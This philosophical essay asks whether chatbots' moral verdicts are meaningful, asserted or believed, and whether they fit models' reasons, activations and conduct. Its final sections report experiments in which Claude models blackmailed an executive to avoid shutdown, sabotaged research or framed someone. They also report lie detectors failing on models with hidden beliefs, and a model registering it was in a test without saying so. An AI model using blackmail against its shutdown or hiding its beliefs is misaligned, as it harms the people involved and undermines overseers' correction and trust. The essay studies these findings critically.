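*Semantic externalists* think that facts outside a speaker's head fix what many of her words refer to. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen use this view to argue that models can refer to things. In a version of their example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye give, Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which she repeats to her teacher. Her claim is about Peano, even though it's false because Gödel proved incompleteness. Lucy can refer to Peano without knowing anything true about him because she picked up his name from people who used it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen think a model can do the same, because its training text consists of words that people have used to refer to things.

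Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that Lucy also needs to intend to use the name as others do. The philosopher Saul Kripke, who helped to found externalism, made this point with the example of a man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark. When the man then uses the name for his pet, he isn't referring to the emperor. But the example may show only that a new intention can break the link with earlier uses, and a model that prints "Napoleon" in a sentence about Waterloo hasn't given the name to something else. According to Millière and Buckner, some philosophers think that a model's design can replace the intention, since developers build models to continue existing patterns of use, while others think that mechanical repetition is enough.

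Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what the book means, even though a photocopier has no intentions. But they think models are different because models aren't sensitive to meaning. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If English* texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would end up with the same parameters as a model trained on English, and would produce the same strings.

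This is probably true, but a photocopier would also make the same marks whichever language they belonged to, and the copy would still mean what the original meant. So a device can pass on meaning without being sensitive to it. The important difference is that a model produces new sentences, but the words in them still have a history, and English has rules for combining them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain why a model's output seems meaningful by comparing it to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like an English sentence. Someone who reads the trail pretends that a competent speaker wrote it, and so gives it what they call *ersatz meaning*. Reading a chatbot's output this way can be useful. If you ask whether any mammals can fly and the chatbot prints "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly", you learn something by taking "bat" to mean the animal. On this view,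 "That would be wrong" has no literal meaning when it comes from a model, but a reader can still ask whether it's true on her interpretation.

The comparison with the ant understates what models do, since the ant's trail resembles a sentence by accident, while a model prints "wrong" because people have used the word in similar contexts. Even critics of machine speech such as Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, grant that when a model prints "It is raining", the sentence has its conventional meaning. Tiehen denies only that it has *speaker meaning*, which is what a speaker means by uttering it.

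### Whether the model asserts them

To assert a sentence is to put it forward as true, in a way that lets others hold the speaker to account for it. According to Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, anything capable of assertion must produce outputs whose function is to describe, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. They add the second condition because assertion is a social practice with rules.

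Butlin and Viebahn think a model with no fine-tuning fails the first condition. Such a model continues whatever text it is given, and if the text is a conspiracy theorist's blog, a good continuation will be false. They allow that fine-tuning for correctness, or for "groundedness", may give a model's outputs the function of describing, but they think the model still can't be sanctioned.

Developers may retrain a model after users give its bad answers low ratings, but this isn't necessarily a sanction, since people also recalibrate thermometers that give wrong readings and nobody thinks of that as a sanction. When a friend gives careless advice, others trust her less, and she has reason to mind. Whether a machine could also have reason to mind may depend on whether it can value anything, and Véliz denies that a machine that can't feel can do so.

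Butlin and Viebahn also discuss *proxy assertions*, which AI systems can generate on behalf of people. If an advice columnist publishes a chatbot's verdict under her own name, she has asserted it and readers can complain to her. It's less clear who, if anyone, asserts the verdict when a woman privately asks a chatbot about her brother's wedding, because the chatbot's developer may have shaped the answer without considering her case.

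#### Respect for the listener

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that assertion depends on a moral attitude:

1. A cooperative speaker has *discursive respect* for her listener, meaning that she is disposed to give proper weight to what the listener wants from the conversation and to act accordingly.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
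3. Making an assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that cooperative speakers do when a conversation goes well.
4. So present-day language models can't make assertions.

The second premise may seem surprising, since developers train chatbots to work out what users want and give it to them. Almotahari defends it by considering what users owe chatbots in return. Suppose you ask a lost-looking stranger whether he needs help, and when he says yes, you tell him you were only curious and walk off. You have wronged him slightly, because you started a joint activity and then didn't do your part. But if you close the browser tab while a chatbot is still answering, you don't owe it an apology or an explanation. Almotahari infers that the chatbot has no discursive respect for you, because if it did, you would owe it some in return.

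The observation about the browser tab is convincing, but it could have another explanation. Almotahari bases the duty to reciprocate on the unfairness of benefiting from someone else's cooperation without contributing your share. Perhaps a chatbot does take proper account of what you want, but you can't treat it unfairly because nothing you do makes it worse off. Almotahari does think models aren't owed respect, because they can't suffer the harm that disrespect causes. That may be true, but it concerns how a chatbot can be treated, while the first premise was about what a speaker is disposed to do for others.

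Almotahari also uses "assertion" in a narrow sense that excludes what very young children say, because adults manage conversations with them instead of expecting full cooperation. Yet a small child who says "That's not fair" when her brother gets more cake may well be making a moral judgement. So even if Almotahari is right about assertion, it doesn't follow that a chatbot can't make moral judgements.

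#### Understanding other minds

Tiehen's argument starts from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's claim that no system can learn about causes purely from statistical associations. For example, church records from Murcia in Spain show that between 1600 and 1836, rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had held prayers for rain in the previous month. The economists who studied the records think droughts explain this, because people pray for rain during droughts and long droughts there tend to end in rain. But the association alone is equally compatible with the theory that the prayers worked.

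Tiehen infers that standard language models don't understand causes. Tiehen concludes that they have no concept of belief or intention either, since understanding minds means understanding, for example, that fear causes people to run away. On a view Tiehen adapts from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, you assert that it's raining when you utter a sentence with that meaning, intending to cause a belief in your listener by getting them to recognise this intention. Nobody can intend to cause a belief without some concept of belief, so on this view the models can't assert anything. Tiehen also thinks that a church's chatbot that printed "Please God, make it rain" in answer to a prayer request wouldn't be praying.

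Tiehen's use of Pearl is the weakest step. A model trained only on dates of prayers and rainfall couldn't identify the right explanation for a correlation between them, but language models also train on what people have written about why it rains. Many now run programs, change a line when one fails, and run it again, which is much closer to doing an experiment than to reading a table of correlations. Tiehen acknowledges that Pearl's claim is controversial and mostly explores what follows if it's true.

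Models also do well on tests of understanding other minds. In one study that Tiehen cites, GPT-4 correctly answered 93% of questions about six layers of mental states ("I know that you believe that I want you to imagine…"), while people answered 82% correctly. Tiehen replies that models may have learnt how words like "believe" go together without having any theory of the mental states the words describe. Correct answers alone can't rule this out.

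The requirement for assertion may also be too strict. In a well-known test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and a child has to say where Sally will look for it. Most children get this wrong until they are about four, but three-year-olds already seem to tell people things. Tiehen concedes that the argument may fail if asserting something only means expressing one's own belief. In that case, whether a chatbot asserts its verdicts depends on whether it believes them.

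#### Claims to rightness

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that people who talk in order to understand each other claim that what they say is true, that it is right by shared norms, and that they are sincere. Listeners can challenge each of these claims. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, applies this account to chatbots and concludes that they can't properly make any of the three claims, because they have no experience of the world that would let them check facts for themselves, no social life among equals, and no inner states to be sincere about.

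The part about social life bears most directly on moral verdicts. If the woman's aunt tells her that skipping the wedding would be wrong, the aunt appeals to their family's norms. The woman can reply that the family never followed those norms when she needed help, and the aunt may have to admit it. According to Monti, a chatbot doesn't share a form of life with the woman, and any claim to rightness in its output derives from claims that people made in the training text.

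This is a good reason to think that the chatbot isn't the woman's partner in working out what her family should expect of its members. It is less convincing as a general account of moral assertion. A realist would say that "That would be wrong" is just a claim about what is true, and that a stranger who had never belonged to any family could make it. Monti's argument also depends on the much-disputed claim that chatbots have no inner states.

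### Whether the model believes them

Some philosophers argue that language models can't have beliefs because training rewards them only for predicting text. In *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2025) reject recent arguments that models can't have beliefs and treat the question as empirical. Training to predict text doesn't settle it, because keeping track of facts may help a model predict. For example, a model that has to continue thousands of news reports about a city may predict them better if it keeps track internally of which bridges are closed. Finding out whether a particular model does this requires examining its internals.

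*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that keeping track of the bridges wouldn't be enough. Beliefs, unlike daydreams, are supposed to be true. A daydream that you are the head chef of a French restaurant can be false without being defective, but a false belief that you are the head chef would be defective. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text are supposed to help with prediction, so a false representation that improved prediction wouldn't be defective. The paper therefore concludes that such a model generally has no beliefs. Fine-tuning can change this if it rewards truthful answers, because the internal states are then also supposed to be true.

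They argue that *coherence norms*, such as the rule against believing both a claim and its negation, apply to models of this second kind. A model that aims at truth may be irrational if it contradicts itself, much as a person would be, whereas a toaster isn't irrational because no such norms apply to it.

To apply these norms to degrees of belief, they need a way to measure how strongly a model believes a claim $p$. They ask "Is it the case that $p$?" and add up the probabilities the model gives to all the ways of saying yes, $as(p)$, and of saying no, $ds(p)$. The model's degree of belief is then

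$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Suppose a model is asked whether it's wrong to read a partner's messages. It gives a probability of 0.63 to yes, 0.07 to no, and 0.30 to answers that are neither. Counting only the yes and no answers, its degree of belief that reading them is wrong is 0.63/0.70, or 0.9. Suppose the same method gives 0.3 for the claim that reading them is not wrong. The two degrees of belief add up to 1.2, but they should add up to 1, because exactly one of the claims can be true.

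Hofweber and colleagues use the Brier score to explain the problem with a model having a degree of belief of 0.9 that reading the messages is wrong and 0.3 that it isn't. The score adds up the squared distances between degrees of belief and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower scores are better. If reading the messages is wrong, the model scores $0.1^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.10$, and if it isn't, the model scores $0.9^2 + 0.7^2 = 1.30$. With degrees of belief of 0.8 and 0.2, it would have scored 0.08 or 1.28. It would have been closer to the truth either way, so a model that aims at truth has a reason to be coherent.

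The formula is less suitable for moral questions than for factual ones because it ignores every answer other than yes or no. If a model gave "It depends on why you're doing it" a probability of 98%, "yes" 1.9% and "no" 0.1%, the formula would assign it a degree of belief of 0.95 that reading the messages is wrong, even though its most likely answer is that it depends. Hofweber and colleagues also warn that the method doesn't work for models that can lie.

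Hofweber and colleagues mention another objection, that fine-tuning for truthfulness really rewards a model for saying what the human raters believe. Developers can partly correct for this on factual questions. If a rater thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia, somebody can look it up. A verdict about the wedding can't be checked in a comparable way. A model could therefore have beliefs about capital cities while its moral verdicts came from states that served only to produce answers people like.

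#### Looking for beliefs inside a model

One way to look for beliefs in a model is to train a *probe*, a small program that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a statement is true. Levinstein and Herrmann tested two existing methods and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. Millière and Buckner report that probes trained on one set of statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. A probe that labels both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true has probably learnt to detect something other than truth, such as whether a sentence resembles encyclopedia text.

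Later work has been only partly more encouraging. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that differed from what they said. The detectors that used the models' internal activity or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that had only been told to lie. Only a detector that read the models' written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (guessing would give 0.5), partly because Cooney had used the written reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

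Role-play makes it harder to say what a lie detector should find. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably. A chatbot's usual persona, a thoughtful and honest adviser, is arguably a character too. If the chatbot outputs "That would be wrong" in that character and a researcher finds a matching internal state, the researcher still has to work out whether the model holds the view or only represents what such an adviser would say.

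Moral beliefs would be harder still to find. Herrmann and Levinstein, whose work Millière and Buckner describe, proposed that a belief-like state should be accurate and coherent, that the same method should detect it across different subjects, and that the model should use it to guide its outputs. Researchers can check accuracy against known facts about cities, but they have no agreed list of moral truths. They could check a probe against common moral opinion instead, but then they might find only the model's representation of what people think.

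According to Millière and Buckner, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that people reliably and literally describe chatbots as answering questions, and that nothing can answer a question without having beliefs and intentions. But Almotahari points out that people also say a printer "says" the ink is low. The way people talk about chatbots is some evidence about whether a chatbot that calls an act wrong believes it is wrong, but it can't settle the question.

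### What changes when the word is "wrong"

Most of these arguments are about words like "bat" and "Peano". Applying them to moral words means extrapolating, and the result depends on what moral words do.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument is strongest for "should", because they count words like it among those whose meaning depends on the speaker's intention. As Talat and colleagues point out, "should" also has non-moral senses. "You shouldn't skip the wedding" might mean only that the woman would regret skipping it, whereas "That would be wrong" is less ambiguous. If nothing inside the chatbot favours one reading of "shouldn't", there may be no fact about which it meant. She can ask, and it will probably tell her, but she can't be sure that its answer reports a meaning that was already settled when it gave the advice.

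#### If "wrong" describes

If "wrong" describes acts, as moral realists think, the reply about public meaning works much as it does for "Peano". The model learnt the word from people who used it with a certain meaning. The sentence "That would be wrong" can be true or false even if the model has never cared about anyone, so meaning may be all that a useful verdict needs, provided there are other grounds to trust it.

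Cappelen and Dever's version of externalism fits moral words less well. In earlier work that Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss, Cappelen and Dever suggested that a system's word can denote the main cause of the information the system received about that word in training. That cause is presumably Peano himself in the case of "Peano", but for "wrong" it could well be people's opinions about what is wrong. The chatbot's "wrong" would then mean something like "what people call wrong", as Hare thought the amoralist's did, and the chatbot couldn't use it to say that people are mistaken.

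The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a related problem about human moral words. Suppose that one model is trained on the writings of a town that lets husbands open their wives' letters, and another on the writings of a town that forbids it. The first prints "That isn't wrong" and the second "That's wrong." These sentences appear to contradict each other, but if whatever causes each town's writers to use "wrong" fixes the word's meaning there, the two sentences could be about different things and both be true. The same would then hold for what the townspeople say, yet they surely disagree. So these causes probably don't fix the meaning of "wrong" on their own, for people or for machines.

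#### If "wrong" expresses disapproval

For an expressivist, someone who sincerely says "That would be wrong" expresses disapproval. A chatbot's moral words could still have meaning even if the chatbot disapproves of nothing. A card in a shop that reads "I'm sorry for your loss" has a clear meaning, though it expresses sympathy only once somebody sends it. Similarly, "wrong" could keep its conventional role as a word for expressing disapproval when a chatbot prints it, but the chatbot would express disapproval only if it had some.

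On this view, it matters a great deal whether a chatbot has attitudes. If it has none, its verdict is like the card in the shop, and the woman can only adopt it as her own or ignore it. Whether the chatbot can assert anything may also be beside the point, because on a simple expressivist view, people's moral remarks don't have the descriptive function that Butlin and Viebahn look for either.

But even people don't always express disapproval when they use moral words. The philosopher Peter Geach pointed out that someone can say "If it's wrong to snoop, it's wrong to get your sister to snoop for you" without disapproving of snooping. Expressivists have to explain what "wrong" means in such sentences, and many have tried. Chatbots use these sentences competently, and the explanation of what the sentences mean may not require the speaker to disapprove of anything at the time.

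#### If meaning lies in inferences

*Conceptual role* theories offer one explanation. They hold that a word's meaning comes from its connections with other words and thoughts, including the inferences it allows. Millière and Buckner describe how Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill use this idea to defend models, pointing out that "justice" is meaningful although it has no clear object to refer to. The theories also seem to suit "wrong", and chatbots generally make the inferences that word allows. For example, if skipping the wedding without warning would be wrong, then the woman has a reason not to do it, she would probably owe her brother an apology if she did, and it would be wrong for her sister to do the same in the same circumstances.

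If a model used "wrong" to mean "what most people call wrong", it should treat the sentence "Most people thought slavery was fine, but it was wrong" as a contradiction. Current chatbots treat it as obviously true. So they don't use "wrong" just to mean "unpopular", even if they learnt the word from people's opinions. This is evidence of how they use the word, but it doesn't show that they condemn slavery.

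Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a pattern of inferences doesn't fix a meaning. They discuss "and", which lets you infer "A and B" from "A" together with "B", and "A" from "A and B". An electrical circuit whose lamp lights only when both switches are on can follow the same pattern without meaning anything. The objection is strong for a pattern as simple as that of "and". It is harder to think of a circuit that coincidentally matches the role of "wrong", with its links to harm, promises, blame, excuses and apology. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that those words need meanings too, and that adding more meaningless words to a pattern doesn't give it meaning.

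Part of the role of the word "wrong" also lies outside language. A person who concludes that an act would be wrong normally has some tendency not to do it. A chatbot that only prints text can reproduce the inferences people make with the word, but it has far fewer chances to show this tendency than one that books flights and sends emails.

Some philosophers who think that meaning depends on inference deny that making the right inferences is enough. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, argues that understanding requires normative statuses that current models don't have, such as being committed to a claim or entitled to make it. Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, applies a similar standard, taken from the philosopher Robert Brandom, to a short answer by Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. On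 Brandom's account, someone who gives a reason takes on commitments, can lose the right to them when they conflict, and then has to repair or withdraw what she said.

Within a single conversation, a chatbot can do something very like this. If the woman points out that it called skipping the wedding wrong after saying that nobody has to attend an event where she will meet a man who hit her, it may well withdraw the verdict and explain why. But unless somebody retrains it or gives it a record of the conversation, the withdrawal does not affect what it tells anyone else. Another woman with the same history could ask the same question a minute later and be told that skipping the wedding would be wrong.

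## Whether verdicts agree with a model's reasons, internal states and conduct

Suppose the woman's aunt tells her that skipping her brother's wedding would be wrong because she promised to come. If the aunt believes this, the promise should be what convinced her, and she should reconsider if she learns that the woman never promised anything. Something in her mind should correspond to the judgement, even when she isn't talking about it. The judgement should also have some influence on what she does the next time she has promised to go somewhere and would rather stay at home. If none of this were true, people would suspect that she didn't hold the view.

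Researchers can look for similar connections in language models. Their findings bear on the ontological objection, because if a moral judgement lies behind a model's verdict, the verdict should fit the model's stated reasons, internal states and conduct. The evidence can't settle the matter for Véliz, who requires feeling, but for functionalists these connections are most of what makes a verdict a moral judgement.

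### Whether the choice fits the reasons

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas. In one, a man called Heinz can't afford a drug that would save his dying wife and considers stealing it. They posed each dilemma in three ways: as a plain question, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with a request to answer as a moral philosopher. They collected more than 600 answers and ran ten analyses on them.

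Other language models sorted the answers into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. Someone at Stage 1 thinks about avoiding punishment ("Heinz will go to prison"), someone at Stage 4 about rules and social order ("stealing is against the law"), and someone at Stage 5 or 6 about abstract principles ("a life matters more than property"). About half of people's answers typically fall in Stage 4 and about a fifth in Stages 5 and 6. Of the answers from the models being tested, 10% fell in Stage 4 and 86% in Stages 5 and 6.

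The models' choices mostly fitted their justifications, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). But some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave Stage 5 or 6 justifications for choices that Kasat and colleagues thought more typical of Stage 3 or 4. Kasat and colleagues call this mismatch *moral decoupling*. They suggest that training has taught models to talk like mature moral reasoners without the thinking that normally produces such talk, which they call *moral ventriloquism*. The mismatch was smallest in two large models with extra training in reasoning.

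The mismatch may come partly from the scoring, though a critic could take it as a sign that the stated reasons don't influence the choice. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not choices. One person may say that Heinz should steal the drug because he would miss his wife, and another because life matters more than property. They make the same choice at different stages, so it is unclear what would make a choice typical of Stage 3.

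Kasat and colleagues also criticize the models for reasoning at nearly the same stage about every dilemma, with averages from 5.28 to 5.61. But answers at the same stage can differ considerably in content. A convinced Kantian would argue from principle about the drug, the runaway trolley and the broken promise, and would probably get a high score each time.

The high scores may not mean much either, because developers reward answers that mention rights and dignity, and Kohlberg's top stages describe that kind of answer. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge this problem and, as a partial check, point to a model trained mainly for coding, which they say scored lower. But its average of 5.33 was higher than that of six of the other twelve models, including GPT-4o.

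Even if a model's choice fits its stated reason, something else may have produced the choice. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. To find out whether a promise affects a verdict about the wedding, researchers have to remove the promise and ask again, as the robustness tests do with other considerations.

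The written reasons may also be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If such a model reaches its verdict before it writes anything, the reasons that follow could accurately describe how it got there or be a plausible defence made up afterwards.

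People also make up defences. In 2012, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people in Sweden to rate moral statements, then secretly reversed the meaning of two of them. About 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for it. Few would conclude that these people had no moral opinions, so one unreliable explanation doesn't show that a model makes no judgements. But there are other grounds for thinking that people have moral opinions, and critics doubt that such grounds exist for models.

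### The same verdict on different grounds

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared models' reasons for their moral verdicts with people's. The study used 500 cases from the ETHICS dataset, 100 from each of its five parts. Seven models and three people, drawn from a pool of five, gave a verdict on each case and their reasons for it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority verdict about 88–89% of the time. The annotators agreed with one another about 88% of the time, so on verdicts alone these models looked much like another annotator.

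The grounds matched less well. For everyday cases and cases about duties, annotators and models could tick several of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of ticks, $A$ and $B$, as

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is the number of principles in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Suppose a person ticks harm and promise-keeping for the wedding, and a model ticks harm and respect. They share one principle out of three, so the overlap is 0.33. The table also includes two questions that allowed only one answer, for which the figures are simple rates of agreement.

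| Grounds | Between annotators | Between the three leading models | Between annotators and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday cases | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles, cases about duties | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| What is wrong or right with an excuse | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Grounds in cases about justice | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

In one of the cases about duties, a driver is asked, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and answers, "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models classed it as morally wrong. Across the cases about duties, the annotators most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time.

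A critic would say that the models are reacting to the theft whether or not it has anything to do with the toll. A model that did this might reject a good excuse from the driver, such as "No, because the road is free on Sundays, which is why I stole the car today." Machidon and colleagues also found that models mentioned promises less often than people did, and respect more often. So a model might tell the woman that skipping the wedding is disrespectful when her family's complaint is that she gave her word.

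Defenders can point out that the annotators also often disagreed with one another about the grounds. For everyday cases, the overlap was 0.42 between two people and only slightly lower, at 0.35, between a person and a model. The human figures are also a rough guide to people in general, because there were only five annotators and they had similar Central European backgrounds. A more varied group might have agreed even less.

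Two people can also make the same judgement for different reasons. One vegetarian may think that eating meat is wrong because animals suffer, and another because farming animals warms the climate, but both are making a moral judgement. The study is better evidence that models weigh moral considerations differently from these annotators than that they don't weigh them at all. As Machidon and colleagues stress, though, it covers only the reasons models give, which may not be what produced their verdicts.

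### Moral concepts inside the model

Researchers study what happens before a model writes its answer by examining its *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examines the activations of 14 models using moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

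They began with about 200 short scenarios for each foundation, and a similar number in which somebody merely breaks a social convention. For each foundation, they averaged the activations for its scenarios and subtracted the average for a contrasting set. At a given layer of the model, this produces a direction

$$v = \frac{\bar{h}_A - \bar{h}_B}{\lVert \bar{h}_A - \bar{h}_B \rVert}$$

where $\bar{h}_A$ is the average activation for, say, the loyalty scenarios, $\bar{h}_B$ is the average for the contrasting ones, and dividing by the length of the difference gives $v$ a length of 1. A new text with activation $h$ gets the score $v \cdot h$, which is higher the further its activation lies in that direction.

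Suppose activations had only two numbers instead of thousands. If the loyalty scenarios averaged (3, 1) and the others (1, 1), the difference would be (2, 0) and the direction (1, 0). A post about a soldier who sold his regiment's secrets might have the activation (2.5, 4) and score 2.5. A post about bad parking, at (0.8, 4), would score 0.8. Measuring a concept from activations in this way is a kind of probing.

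Yu and colleagues tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven models trained only to predict text, each of the five directions separated the moral texts from the baseline of broken conventions better than chance. The separation was sometimes modest. The paper's minimum is that a moral text outscored a baseline text more than 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that models learn to distinguish kinds of moral concern from human writing alone. Later training strengthened some of these distinctions and weakened others.

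A probe might detect something that the model never uses. To rule this out, Yu and colleagues also did *steering*, which means changing the activations while the model is running:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength and direction of the push. In the example with two numbers, a push of 2 turns (2.5, 4) into (4.5, 4), and a push of −2 turns it into (0.5, 4). Yu and colleagues applied such pushes while each model answered a questionnaire about the five foundations. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the push. A model rated loyalty as more important when pushed towards it and less important when pushed the other way.

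These results make it hard to argue that moral words are only surface patterns in these models. A defender can say that the models have some of the parts a moral judgement would need. But it is possible to have a concept without endorsing a claim that uses it. A historian of the Inquisition must understand heresy well, and a brain scan might even show when she is thinking about it, but she needn't believe that heretics did anything wrong.

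A language model is in a similar position, because its training text includes both speeches by generals who praise loyalty and diaries by deserters who mock it. A representation of loyalty helps the model predict both. A model with no further training will continue the deserter's diary as readily as the general's speech, and Yu and colleagues found the directions in models of this kind. So the directions alone can't show which side a model takes, if it takes one.

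Steering a model along the loyalty direction can make it rate loyalty higher or lower. This shows that the direction affects the model's answers, but not whether the model had a view to begin with. Researchers can shift people's moral judgements physically too, so a critic can't conclude that a model has no sincere convictions just because its answers are easy to change. In 2010, Liane Young and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to a region of the brain above and behind the right ear, and people then judged failed attempts to harm someone less harshly, though they were presumably still making moral judgements.

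Better evidence of endorsement would be an internal state that is present when a model gives its own verdict on the wedding and absent when it only reports what the aunt thinks. The state should persist when the model plays a villain who gives the opposite verdict, and it should affect what the model does. Yu and colleagues didn't test for such a state, but newer tools might help to do so.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to turn activations into readable text. One copy of a model describes an activation in words, another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Using this method on Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers found cases where the model had registered that it was in a test but its output didn't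 mention it. The same method could be used to check whether the descriptions accompanying a verdict on the wedding are about the promise or about what the user wants to hear. The training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, though, so the researchers checked their cases with other methods.

### From giving advice to behaving well

The most direct evidence about conduct comes from an experiment at Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where misbehaviour would help the model reach a goal. In one, an AI system that handles a company's email learns that the man about to shut it down is having an affair, and it can threaten to expose him. The others offered chances to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

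Some models that blackmailed Kyle first wrote that using the affair "could be considered blackmail" and then cited their main goal as a reason to do it anyway. Most people would say that a person who did this partly recognised that the act was wrong and did it regardless.

Kutasov and colleagues then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. In one set, users described situations in which they could get something reasonable by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the assistant gave them careful advice. The model never faced a dilemma itself in these examples. The table shows how often the model misbehaved afterwards, averaged over the three kinds of dilemma.

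| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also discusses its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much text of that kind | about 1% |
| Advice to users, with a tenth as much text as the 10,000 dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice without a final round of rewriting | 19% |

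(The paper's introduction gives the result for advice as zero.) In the final round of rewriting, Claude compared each piece of advice with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and revised it to fit. Without this step the training hardly helped, so the content of the advice mattered a great deal. The model trained on the full set also did best on a broader automated test of behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the narrower test improved results on that test but didn't make the model behave better elsewhere.

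This is good evidence for a defender. If a model's moral advice were a habit of speech separate from its conduct, training it to advise users better shouldn't have stopped it from blackmailing Kyle. Showing the model reasons also worked much better than showing it only the right behaviour, as one would expect if it had learnt something more general than a list of forbidden acts.

A critic can reply that the experiment doesn't show that verdicts influence conduct, because the training may have taught the model to play a more scrupulous character who both gives better advice and behaves better. Some of Kutasov and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Models they trained on documents about the constitution answered differently depending on whether they were asked "what do you think" or "what does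 Claude think". Even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this difference. A critic can therefore question whose opinion a verdict expresses.

The reply about character is weaker than it looks, because a person's character also explains both her advice and her conduct. We don't dismiss an honest woman's condemnation of lying because her honesty explains it. But the dependence on a name is stranger, and it suggests that the model behaved well partly because it was playing a role, which it didn't always do.

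People's conduct is also only loosely connected with their moral opinions. When the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors, 60% of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their previous evening meal, about the same proportion as among all the professors. Discussion can change conduct somewhat. In a later study by Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, the share of students' campus food purchases that included meat fell from 52% to 45% after they took part in a class on the ethics of eating meat. The share didn't change among students who had discussed charity instead.

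The fall from 22% to 1% in Claude's misbehaviour is much larger. The comparison favours the model, though, because Kutasov and colleagues changed its parameters directly, while the students only attended a class, which didn't stop them from liking hamburgers. The model's dilemmas were also fictional and covered only a few situations, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that it would behave well everywhere.

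### When the verdict and the act come apart

Other research suggests that good answers don't reliably lead to good conduct. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that six of seven models often did something in a simulated task that, when asked separately, they said would harm real people. The researchers suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. More broadly, Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

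A critic would expect this if training had produced a habit of answering moral questions well and separate habits for completing tasks. The worry is serious for anyone who hopes to predict a model's behaviour by asking for its moral opinions. It also weakens the defender's best evidence, because Kutasov and colleagues may have found a case where training happened to carry over.

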